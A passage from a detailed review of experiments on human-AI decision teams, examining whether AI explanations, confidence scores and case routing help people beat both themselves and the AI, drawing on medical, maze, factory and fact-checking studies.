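| Final accuracy | 77.3% | 88.2% |

Both groups had ample room to improve on the AI, about as much as if their errors and the AI's were independent. Doctors reading X-rays with the AI scored about nine points higher than either they or the AI did alone. Those reading MRI scans did worse than the AI alone because they rejected five in six of its useful corrections. The X-ray study had only seven doctors, and the AI in the MRI study was simulated, so comparing the two doesn't show why the first group was more receptive.

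By Campagner and colleagues' counts, doctors in all four studies kept at least 84% of the answers that only they had right. When only the AI was right, they rejected its answer more often than they adopted it. They lost accuracy mainly by relying on the AI too little. This suggests the opposite of the researchers' explanation for the four failures, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it.

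Two other papers treat overlap more generally. In the model from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), complementary performance is possible only if the AI is strong enough to help but not so strong that people should leave the decision to it. This range narrows from both ends as people and the AI have more information in common. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives how human and AI errors must correlate for complementarity and finds that current models do not naturally meet these conditions on a range of real-world forecasting benchmarks. Prompts designed to make a model's errors differ from people's had limited effect.

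### When a null result counts against explanations

If explanations fail to improve accuracy, readers need to know how much improvement was possible. A study should at least report how often the person and the AI were both right, only one of them was right (and which one), or neither was right on the cases in the experiment. A two-step trial provides these counts directly. A one-step trial needs a separate group to judge the same cases unaided, and even then it can give only averages across people.

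The study should also estimate how much of that room an ideal decision-maker could use, since some of it may be luck. It needs a group that saw the same advice without explanations and a margin of error that is small compared with the usable room. The income experiment by Zhang and colleagues falls short on the last two points, with nine people in each group and little sign that people knew anything the model did not.

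The beer reviews are a harder case because it is unclear how much people could have improved on the AI. The AI scored 84% and teams with confidence scores reached 89%, so there must have been room for at least five points of improvement. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 97%, about 13 points above the AI. Explanations could then have added eight more points, but the confidence interval suggests that they added half a point at most. If there was room for only five points, teams with confidence scores had already gained them all, and explanations could not have raised accuracy further.

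The LSAT result is more informative. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* found that participants in every group, including those given explanations, did substantially worse than the ideal decision-maker. They had room to improve, but the expert-written arguments did not significantly help them do so. This is evidence against those arguments, but not against every explanation on the LSAT. In the later experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations corrected more of its mistakes than students who saw only its answers.

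## Whether bringing people closer to a better AI counts as success

Many of the teams in these experiments were more accurate than people alone but less accurate than the AI alone. Critics treat that as a failure because the AI would have done better without the person. Someone who cannot leave the decision to the AI may see it as a success.

### The case for counting it as a success

The clinical data that Campagner and colleagues analysed include a study in which 21 medical professionals read heart tracings with help from a simulated AI. Across 840 readings, they were right 59.3% of the time alone and 66.4% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 70.0% of the time. (These percentages, and those given below from the same source, are calculated from the published counts.) The AI's help prevented a net 60 errors. Always taking its answer would have prevented another 30, but a hospital that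 requires a doctor's judgement does not have that option. The net gain of 60 correct readings is also equally valuable whether the doctors weighed each piece of advice or simply deferred to the AI more often.

Even critics of explanations accept part of this argument. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations rarely lead to complementary performance, which they call the "holy grail" of human-AI teams. But they concede that regulations may require human judgement on tasks where the AI is more accurate, and that bringing the team up to the AI's level may then be desirable. They add that explanations can help by making people more likely to trust the AI's recommendation.

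Accuracy may also be the wrong measure of success. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in radiology or bail decisions a few rare errors can be extremely harmful, so it may be worth keeping a person involved even if the AI is more accurate on average. Suppose that in 1,000 cases an AI makes 40 ordinary errors and 4 severe ones, while a team makes 60 ordinary errors and 1 severe one. The AI is more accurate, at 95.6% against 93.9%. But if a severe error does 50 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the AI's errors do 240 units of harm and the team's do 110. This is a good reason to keep a person involved but not to have them defer to the AI, because they have to recognise the severe errors and reject the AI's answer.

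Fok and Weld list other aims that may matter more than accuracy, including speed, mental effort, fairness and transparency. Explanations may also help developers find faults in a model, help regulators audit it, or teach people patterns they can use in later decisions. A tool that helped doctors work faster without making more mistakes would be useful even if doctors using it never outperformed the AI. But the AI alone would usually be faster, so speed is a reason to assist people only when a person has to make the decision.

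### The critics' reply

Vaccaro and colleagues observe that most people who discuss the potential of human-AI systems assume the combination should outperform both the human and the AI, since otherwise they would use the better one alone. Using a team that does worse than its AI requires some other justification, such as a legal requirement that a human make the decision. But that requirement raises the question of what the human is there to do.

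A doctor who nearly always follows the AI may still serve the purpose of having someone who can answer for the decision, but such deference defeats the purpose of catching the AI's mistakes. Fok and Weld call it arguably naive to believe that a person provides meaningful oversight when explanations mainly induce blind trust. Under the formula for switching, people who adopt the AI's answer whenever they disagree with it match its accuracy exactly and correct none of its errors.

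Advice can weaken this check even when a team does better than either the person or the AI alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reanalyses the beer reviews, book reviews and LSAT questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The teams did better on average than people or the AI alone, but people with the AI's help did worse than people without it on all 23 items that the AI got wrong. For the beer reviews, the published figures imply that unaided people correctly judged about 85% of the reviews that the AI got wrong, and assisted people about 72%. Assisted people more than made up for this on the other reviews, but the loss would matter to an organisation that employed them to catch the AI's errors.

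Deference also helps only while the AI is more accurate than its users, and by the switching formula it lowers accuracy once they are more accurate than the AI. An explanation that persuades people whether or not the AI is right will keep persuading them if the AI gets worse or is used on unfamiliar cases.

Finally, people may defer just as readily without explanations. A plain statement of the model's accuracy took Lai and Tan's participants to 74.6%, against 72.5% for the heatmap. Fok and Weld agree that when past experience shows the AI to be more reliable, deferring to it can be sensible even with no information about the case at hand. A record of its past accuracy is enough for that. (Whether an individual user is rational to accept explained advice is a separate question.)

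The defence is therefore strongest when the question is whether to provide an AI at all. A hospital whose doctors must make the decision should compare doctors who have the AI with doctors who do not, and the 60 corrected heart readings count in favour of providing it. Someone deciding whether to add explanations has to show that they do more than a simple, honest statement of the AI's accuracy, and the fact that people do better with the AI than without it cannot show that.

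### What 106 experiments found

In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues applied both standards to experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Their search returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These papers described 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many tested several displays or outcomes. Lai and Tan's 2018 experiment was too early to be included.

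The experiments measured performance in different units, such as the percentage of correct answers or the error in a price. To compare them, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

*g* = *J* × (team's average − baseline's average) / pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much participants differ, and *J* is a correction slightly below 1 that matters mainly in small samples. In the beer-review experiment, people scored 82% alone and 89% with confidence scores. If the standard deviation was nine points in both groups, *g* is about 0.8. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

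| | Effect sizes | Team against people alone | Team against the better partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI better alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| People better alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| With explanations | 142 | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| Without explanations | 228 | 0.65 | −0.21 |
| Decisions | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creating content | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

Across all the experiments, the 95% confidence interval is 0.53 to 0.74 for the comparison with people alone and −0.39 to −0.07 for the comparison with the better partner. When people were the better partner, both columns compare the team with people alone. Their values, 0.40 and 0.46, differ because they come from two statistical models that each cover all 370 effect sizes. When the researchers analysed only the 121 effect sizes where people were the better partner, they got 0.39 for both.

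Explanations made no significant difference by either standard, which is a problem for the defence of augmentation. If explanations reliably moved people towards a better AI, teams with explanations should have outperformed unaided people by more than teams without them did, but the gains were about the same. The comparison is mostly between different experiments on different tasks, so it could hide a benefit in some of them. Experiments that randomly assign people to see explanations or not provide better evidence about any particular kind of explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that researchers give explanations less attention and study which tasks suit people and which suit AI.

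The effects varied widely around these averages. The researchers estimated that 97.7% of the variation was due to something other than sampling error when teams were compared with the better partner, and 93.8% when they were compared with people alone. In the comparison with the better partner, the underlying effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average effect. Many teams beat both partners. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 of 315 effect sizes (44%) were positive. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites the meta-analysis for a success rate of only 30%. The paper doesn't explain that figure, which may come from a different way of counting.

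The average effect relative to the better partner also rose over time, from −0.56 for studies published in 2020 and −0.47 for 2021 to 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues see this as possible progress, perhaps because researchers had begun designing experiments to produce complementary performance. The overall average of −0.23 is therefore a poor guide even to the latest studies in the sample, which ends before most experiments with explanations from large language models.

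The favourable figure of 0.64 may also overstate the true average. Small studies tended to report larger gains over unaided people, which can happen when researchers and journals prefer to publish successes. The comparison with the better partner showed no such pattern.

### Fake reviews and birds

In the meta-analysis, results differed most between experiments in which the AI outperformed people and those in which people outperformed the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, says such a person is "probably better than AI at knowing when to trust the AI".

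Their illustration comes from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), which used the same design for several tasks. The AI was 73% accurate on each task. On fake hotel reviews, where the AI outperformed people, people working with it scored 69%, below the AI alone. People outperformed the AI on photographs of birds, and there the team scored 90%, higher than either alone.

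Each task had three groups of about 25 people. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's answers, and a third saw the answers along with warnings about the kinds of case on which the AI did badly. The researchers scripted the answers so that everyone who saw them got 8 errors in 30 cases. The AI was wrong on 1 of the 20 ordinary cases and on 7 of the 10 cases of two difficult kinds, such as very short reviews or two similar species of woodpecker. The researchers told both groups with the AI's help that it was 90% accurate.

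The team scores of 69% and 90% appear to come from people who saw the warnings. They match the gains reported for that group, and people who saw only the AI's answers did not significantly outperform unaided people on either task. The bird result therefore does not show that skilled people naturally know when to trust an AI. Participants who saw the AI's answers without warnings did worse on the two woodpeckers than people with no AI. Performance recovered only when the warnings told participants that the AI often confused the two.

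The review result doesn't fit the hypothesis any better. A review is either genuine or fake, so if a warning gives the AI's accuracy on some kind of review as 20%, the best response is to reverse its answer. Someone who knew nothing about fake reviews could have followed the AI on the ordinary reviews, reversed its answers on the two difficult kinds, and got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. Participants could therefore have beaten the AI by acting on the warnings, without any skill at the task. But they were not significantly more accurate on the difficult reviews than people without the AI, and most of their gain came from following the AI on ordinary reviews.

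Cabrera and colleagues also tested a third task, sorting satellite images, which Vaccaro and colleagues do not discuss in this comparison. People scored about 90% alone, so they had a larger advantage over the AI than they did with birds. If the hypothesis about skill is right, they should have been especially good at using the AI's advice, but neither form of assistance significantly improved their accuracy. This may be because they had less room to improve. The three tasks also differed in the number of possible answers and in how obvious the AI's errors were, so relative accuracy is only one of several possible causes of the different results.

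### Why teams with a better AI fall short more often

The experiments in the meta-analysis were not randomly assigned a stronger or weaker AI, so those with a stronger AI may have differed in other ways, such as having harder tasks or less skilled participants. Even if the experiments had been alike in every other respect, the contrast between −0.54 and 0.46 could arise without any difference in how well people judged advice, because the baseline is whichever partner performs better, the human or the AI.

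Suppose people's errors are independent of the AI's, and people adopt the AI's answer in 60% of the cases where only the AI is right and 20% of the cases where only they are right. If people are 60% accurate and the AI is 80% accurate, the team scores 76.8%, which is 3.2 points below the AI alone. If people are 80% accurate and the AI is 60% accurate, the same behaviour gives 80.8%, which is 0.8 points above the people alone. Only the second team succeeds by the standard of beating its more accurate member, although both groups of people are equally good at telling right advice from wrong.

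This happens because these people favor their own answers, which hurts their results more when the AI's answers are better. If they favored the AI's answers equally strongly, adopting 80% of its useful corrections and 40% of its harmful ones, the pattern would reverse. Humans made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, so a general preference for one's own answer could produce much of the contrast.

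In a real example from Campagner and colleagues' clinical data, doctors assisted by a simulated AI judged two kinds of endoscopic video, one for signs of bleeding and one for the severity of ulcerative colitis.

| | Bleeding | Colitis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 73.0% | 82.6% |
| AI alone | 83.5% | 80.0% |
| Doctors with the AI | 77.9% | 84.2% |
| Corrected their error when only the AI was right | 37% | 34% |
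| Gave up a right answer when only they were right | 15% | 22% |

The doctors looking for bleeding gained about five points from the AI, while the doctors assessing colitis gained less than two. The first group was also better at telling good advice from bad, accepting slightly more of the useful corrections and fewer of the harmful ones. Yet only the second group achieved complementary performance, because it started out more accurate than the AI.

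Doctors became more accurate with the AI's advice in all seven of these clinical datasets, but they beat the AI only in the three where they had been more accurate than it to begin with. Failing to beat a better AI is therefore weak evidence that people cannot judge its advice. Still, in the other four datasets, patients would have received more correct diagnoses from the AI alone.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

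Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer another reason why teams did poorly. Their paper, which first appeared in December 2025, responds to the meta-analysis. They re-examined its 74 studies and found that few gave people a real opportunity to learn how to use the AI. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, without practice, and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only ten studies gave this feedback.

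When people had explanations but no feedback, the average effect against the better partner was −0.31. With both, it was 0.30, though the range of plausible values included zero. Berger and colleagues infer that people may need feedback to learn when to trust an explained recommendation, but they acknowledge that this is a correlation. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, and the estimate for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 effect sizes.

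The experiments that isolate the effect of explanations give this idea less support. Zhang et al., Bansal et al., and Alufaisan et al. all told participants the correct answer after each case, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three experiments. In Bansal et al.'s experiment, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, whether or not they saw explanations. Feedback may help people work with an AI without making explanations more useful. An experiment that randomly assigned both feedback and explanations could settle this.

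### Objections to complementary performance as a standard

Some philosophers object to treating complementary performance as the goal, whatever the experiments find. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that it has four weaknesses:

- It has little theory behind it, so it doesn't explain how a person and an AI should combine their judgements.
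- Researchers can measure it only once they know the right answers, which is too late to help someone make the decision.
- It compares accuracies without asking whether any of them is good enough. A poor AI and an unskilled person can meet the standard by being slightly less bad together, and a good average can hide failures for some groups of people.
- It ignores the size of the gain and the time, effort and training needed to achieve it.

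They propose treating complementary performance, where a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, as evidence that their way of working is reliable. On their account, a patient has good reason to accept a diagnosis if it comes from a process that usually gives adequate results in similar cases. A record of complementary performance helps support the view that a process is reliable, as do proper validation, training and monitoring after the system goes into use.

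Such a record is neither necessary nor sufficient. If an AI never makes a mistake, no team can beat it, but a doctor who always follows it will always be right. Patients would have good reason to accept that doctor's diagnoses, even though the team fails the usual standard. The example supports the defence of augmentation, because it shows that a team can be excellent without beating its AI. It also illustrates the critics' complaint, since the doctor adds nothing to the accuracy of the diagnoses.

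Most of the four objections apply equally to augmentation. Researchers also need the right answers to measure it, and the measure also compares one accuracy with another and ignores cost. A tool that raises people's accuracy from 30% to 40% is a success by that standard but may still be unfit for use. The objections are reasons to report more than one number, and they do not favour either standard.

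### A theorem about choosing between two answers

A proof in Ferrario (2026), *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, seems to go much further than these objections. It shows that a team can never achieve complementarity if its final answer is always either the person's or the AI's, whatever the task and however well the team chooses. On a yes-or-no question, nearly all assisted decisions are choices of this kind, so the theorem appears to contradict every experiment in which a team beat both partners.

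The conflict disappears once the baselines are clear. The usual definition averages each partner's performance over all the cases and then takes the better average. Ferrario takes the better of the two answers on every single case and then averages. In terms of loss, which measures how wrong an answer is, the two versions are:

usual gain = lower of the two partners' average losses − team's average loss

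Ferrario's gain = average of the lower loss on each case − team's average loss

With Ferrario's baseline, a team whose answer is always one of the two available cannot have a positive gain. Its answer on each case can be no better than the better of the two, so the same is true of its average. A team that always picked the better answer would only equal the baseline, for a gain of zero. In one of Ferrario's examples, such a team has a gain of 2 by the usual definition and 0 by the stricter one.

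Results from real teams show how far apart the baselines are. In the data from Campagner and colleagues, doctors reading spinal X-rays with an AI were 88.2% accurate, easily beating the usual baseline of the better partner alone. But at least one partner was right in 95.1% of cases, so by Ferrario's definition the team fell about seven points short. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* applies a similar benchmark to the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, taking the AI's answer whenever it is right and an unaided person's answer otherwise. On this measure, teams achieved between 21% and 38% of the possible gain over the better partner.

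Other formal work confirms that choosing between two answers can produce complementary performance in the usual sense. People who only choose between the two answers can meet the conditions Campagner and colleagues derived for beating both partners. Guo, Wu and Yiu study rules that combine two answers and the confidence behind each. In their model, a team can beat both partners if the partners' errors are not too strongly correlated, and the best rule selects one of the two answers by a weighted comparison of confidence.

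Ferrario accepts both baselines as legitimate but recommends the stricter one where individual errors matter, as in medical diagnosis. The stricter baseline reveals missed opportunities that an average can hide. A team can still beat it on numerical tasks, because the team can combine two answers instead of choosing one. If a house is worth $300,000 and the two estimates are $280,000 and $320,000, their average is more accurate than either.

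However, the stricter baseline is too high for judging whether a team should exist. A hospital can choose between a doctor, an AI and a doctor with an AI, but it cannot always pick the answer that will turn out to be right. By Ferrario's definition, a team of two people who answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins falls 25 percentage points short of the baseline, although nobody could have done better with the same information.

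## Whether explanations help when people can check the answer

Most explanations in these experiments showed what had influenced the AI, such as the words or facts it weighted most heavily. Readers then had to judge whether those influences had led to the right answer. Fok and Weld argue that this is why explanations have so rarely helped. They say an explanation can produce complementary performance only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer with less effort than solving the case themselves.

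### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Fok and Weld's main example is an AI that decides whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. People who see only the answer "yes" must trust the AI, ignore it or search the maze themselves. If the AI also draws the path, they can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, where finding a solution probably takes exponential time but checking a proposed one is fast.

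Highlighted text can work in the same way. Suppose someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. Now suppose the AI labels a film review positive and highlights some praise for the special effects. The reviewer may still go on to call the film terrible, so the reader has to check the label by reading the whole review, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

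Checkable answers can be useful even when they come from an AI that is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine a task with 1,000 possible answers, on which a person, Avery, is right 80% of the time and the AI only 10%. If Avery can recognise the AI's right answers and solves the other cases alone, the expected score is 82%, which is the AI's 10% plus 80% of the remaining 90%. If Avery always took the AI's answer, the expected score would be 10%. In the switching formula's terms, the 82% assumes that Avery always switches when only the AI is right and never when only Avery is right.

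Many explanations let people check an answer only partially. If a drawn path through a maze crosses a wall, that path fails, but another path may work. If the question were which of three exits is closest, a path to one exit would show only that people can reach it. Fok and Weld predict that an explanation would help with this question if it showed the shortest path to each exit.

Lists of influential features usually allow even less checking. An AI can give a believable reason for a wrong answer, which leaves the reader no cause for suspicion, or a bad reason for a right answer, which may lead the reader to reject the answer. A reader who avoids that mistake still has to solve the case from scratch. Some predictions can't be verified when people make the decision. For example, whether a defendant will reoffend depends partly on events that have not happened yet.

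Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness, a common goal of explainable AI, largely irrelevant for a single decision. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. But a valid path through a maze proves that the maze can be solved, whether or not the AI used that path to reach its answer.

They also see a parallel in psychological research on groups. A group can solve a mathematical puzzle if one member has the right answer and the others can recognise it as right once they see the solution. On matters of judgement, such as whether to grant a loan, nobody can demonstrate the answer in this way.

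### Twenty-nine earlier results

Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the answer and whether the team achieved complementary performance.

| | Results | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation not checkable | 21 | No |
| Explanation not checkable | 3 | Yes, but also without explanations |
| Explanation checkable | 5 | Yes |

The three unclear results include the review and LSAT experiments by Bansal and colleagues, where people did just as well with confidence scores as with explanations. The five successes involved quiz bowl, questions about Wikipedia articles, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that people answered in conversation with a language model. If checkable explanations are this rare, we would expect teams with and without explanations to do about equally well, as Vaccaro and colleagues found when they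 pooled the teams' results.

The match between explanations that people could check and explanations that helped is almost too neat. Fok and Weld classified explanations whose results were already public, and they did not measure how long a check took or how often it succeeded. Written arguments appear in both the checkable and uncheckable groups, so the type of explanation did not determine the classification. Someone who already knows that an explanation failed may easily conclude that people could not have checked it.

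At least one of the five successes is also doubtful. Fok and Weld had worked on the study by Bansal and colleagues, which listed the quiz bowl experiment among eight results in which no team beat the AI. Two years later, they counted the same experiment as a case of complementary performance. The maze experiments are better evidence for their view because the researchers varied how hard the AI's answers were to check.

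### Mazes of different sizes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues proposed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the reward. Reading an argument about an LSAT question takes about as much effort as answering the question, so many people will do neither and accept the AI's answer. An explanation should reduce overreliance when the task is hard and checking the answer is easy.

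Each maze had four possible exits, but only one was connected to the start. The researchers simulated an AI that picked the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the exit it chose, and others also saw a highlighted path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. Participants practised with feedback, then solved the test mazes without finding out whether they were right.

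The first experiment had 340 participants. Half were tested on 30 small and medium mazes, and the other half on 15 large ones. The table gives the estimated reduction in overreliance from seeing the path. Positive numbers mean that people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. The numbers are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model because the paper shows the percentages only in charts.

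| Maze size | Reduction in overreliance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

Only the result for the largest mazes clearly differs from zero. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a reduction for the medium mazes, and the wide interval is consistent with one. In the largest mazes, people who saw the path also chose the right exit more often than people who saw only the AI's answer, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

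In pilot studies, people had solved 83.5% of the mazes alone, so the AI was slightly less accurate than its users on average. It may have been more accurate than them on the largest mazes, because the researchers kept small mazes only if all six people in a pre-test solved them, and larger mazes only if at least one of the six got them wrong. But deference cannot explain the main result, because people who saw the path accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers.

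The second experiment made the explanation harder to use. Another 170 people saw the path as a written list of steps ("left, up, right, up"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people with the highlighted path, in both medium and large mazes, and about as many as people with no explanation. The list and the highlighted path contained the same information, so the effort of checking probably made the difference. (The researchers took the highlighted-path group from the first experiment, so chance did not decide who saw which version.)

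In the third experiment, the researchers made the AI's errors obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. With so few people, each shown only three wrong answers, the true rate could be somewhat above zero, but the result shows how far an easy check can reduce overreliance.

The last two experiments concerned rewards. In one, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the bonus was larger, and the highlighted path again reduced overreliance. In the other, 76 people chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. They valued explanations more when they saved more effort, giving up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes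 than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

Before they turned to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran two studies using questions about Wikipedia text, with the AI's answer highlighted in the passage. Such highlighting is a checkable explanation by Fok and Weld's account. The researchers saw no large effect and stopped both studies early. Many participants reported skimming the text for key words, even when it was five paragraphs long, so the highlights may have saved them little work. That fits the theory, but it also means the researchers found their positive results only after changing the task.

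The mazes also had ideal explanations. Whenever the AI's answer was wrong, the line it drew went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line would find the error. When an AI misreads a medical scan, its explanation may not contain an error that is so easy to see.

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested real AI explanations with people who did similar work for a living. In a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. Online, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed at least one. All participants saw the AI's score from 0 to 100 for each image and knew that a score below 90 indicated a possible problem. About half also saw a heatmap that marked the suspicious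 areas.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of people's accuracy on normal images and their accuracy on abnormal ones. The 28 defective boards therefore counted as much in total as the 172 good ones.

| | Circuit boards | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone (balanced accuracy) | 95.6% | 82.2% |
| People with the score | 88.6% | 79.1% |
| People with the score and heatmap | 96.3% | 83.8% |
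| Followed the AI when it was right, score only | 93.5% | 72.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was right, with heatmap | 98.6% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong, score only | 86.4% | 57.7% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong, with heatmap | 96.9% | 50.8% |

The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points in the factory and 4.7 among the radiologists, and both gains were statistically significant. Participants with heatmaps worked about as fast as the others. Neither experiment had a group without the AI, so we cannot calculate the accuracy gap between the AI and unaided people, or tell whether people did better with the AI than without it. The best test of whether participants were simply deferring to the AI is therefore what they did when it was wrong.

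The factory workers pass this test, because with heatmaps they accepted more of the AI's correct judgements and fewer of its wrong ones. But the evidence comes from very few errors. The published percentages imply that the AI misjudged only 5 of the 200 boards, missing two defects and rejecting three good boards. Nearly all of the workers' improvement therefore came from following the AI when it was right.

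The radiologists do not pass, because with heatmaps they followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. The AI misjudged 5 of the 50 X-rays, so its ordinary accuracy was 90%. Based on the figures in the table, the radiologists' ordinary accuracy was about 71% with the score alone and 79% with the heatmap, a gain of 8.0 points. Their agreement with the AI rose from about 69% to 79%. An indiscriminate increase in agreement of this size would have raised their ordinary accuracy by 7.5 points, nearly the whole gain. This closely resembles the result with the hotel reviews.

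The comparison also depends heavily on the measure. Radiologists with heatmaps narrowly beat the AI on balanced accuracy but were 11 points behind it on ordinary accuracy. The radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions, with or without heatmaps, compared with 71.4% for the AI, but they raised many more false alarms. Senoner and colleagues consider a missed lesion much worse than an unnecessary further scan, which is a good reason to prefer balanced accuracy here.

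The two groups may have differed because factory workers could check the heatmap's marks more easily than radiologists could. Factory workers also saw a picture of a faultless board, so they could compare the marked spot with it and see whether a component was missing. A mark on an X-ray shows a radiologist where to look, but the radiologist still has to decide whether the shadow is a lesion. Senoner and colleagues did not test this idea. They did repeat the factory task with crowd workers, whose balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 points with heatmaps, so people apparently needed little expertise to use them.

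### Giving people only the cases where the AI is unsure

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, removed the reward for deferring to a more accurate AI by letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident and giving people the rest. They consider this important for human oversight of AI because developers use people's judgements to train and monitor AI systems, and unreliable judgements can reward answers that only look good.

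The task was to decide whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate. The sentences came from answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority's verdict as correct.

The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that produced this verdict.

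In the first wave of the experiment, 475 crowd workers judged the sentences without the AI's help. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. The researchers also took the majority vote on each sentence and used it as the final answer for the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower.

| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 least certain | The other 1,638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% | 92.4% |
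| People's majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% | 82.2% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. When people decided the 280 sentences and the AI decided the others, overall accuracy was 89.3%, significantly higher than the AI's 87.7%. The combination therefore achieved complementary performance without anyone having to judge the AI's advice.

Routing cases this way works only if the AI's confidence score can identify in advance cases on which people are more accurate than the AI. Here the AI's accuracy fell much more than people's on the sentences it was uncertain about, so their errors only partly overlapped. In the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the model was more accurate than people at every level of confidence, so the same method would not have improved accuracy. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so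 the gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences. A range of other thresholds also produced a gain.

Routing also makes it much easier to test whether assistance improves people's judgement. Over all 1,918 sentences, individuals would have gained 12.6 points by always adopting the AI's verdict. On the 280 uncertain sentences, the AI was less accurate than the people, so deferring to it would have lowered their scores. If assistance raises people's accuracy on these sentences, deference cannot be the reason. Any improvement on them also raises the accuracy of the whole system, which already outperforms the AI.

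### Evidence without a verdict

In the second wave, Jain and colleagues compared one unaided group with nine groups that saw different parts of the AI's output. Each person was in only one group. Unaided individuals scored 67.3% on the 280 uncertain sentences. (One chart's caption gives 69.3%, but the statistical analysis uses 67.3%.) People who saw the AI's search results and its selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, scored 73.3%. This was the only kind of assistance that significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.023). People who saw the search results without the quotations scored 68.7%.

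Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts lowered accuracy to 69.8%. The table below shows why. Except for the 61.4%, the figures in the first two columns are estimates calculated from the published averages and regression results.

| What people saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | about 71% | 61.4% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | about 80% | 61–65% | 73.3% |
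| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | about 88% | about 43% | 69.8% |

The quotations helped people when the AI's verdict was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but did serious harm when it was wrong. The AI was right about roughly 169 of these sentences and wrong about 111, so the harm cancelled most of the benefit. The harm cancels less of the benefit where the AI is right more often. Jain and colleagues found that some other kinds of assistance did better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident.

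When the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict and a confidence score without its reasoning also did significantly worse than unaided people. For people who saw the verdict alone, the drop was not statistically significant. The researchers also tried showing people an argument that the sentence was accurate alongside an argument that it was not. Accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of unaided people, perhaps because participants had twice as much text to read as with any other display.

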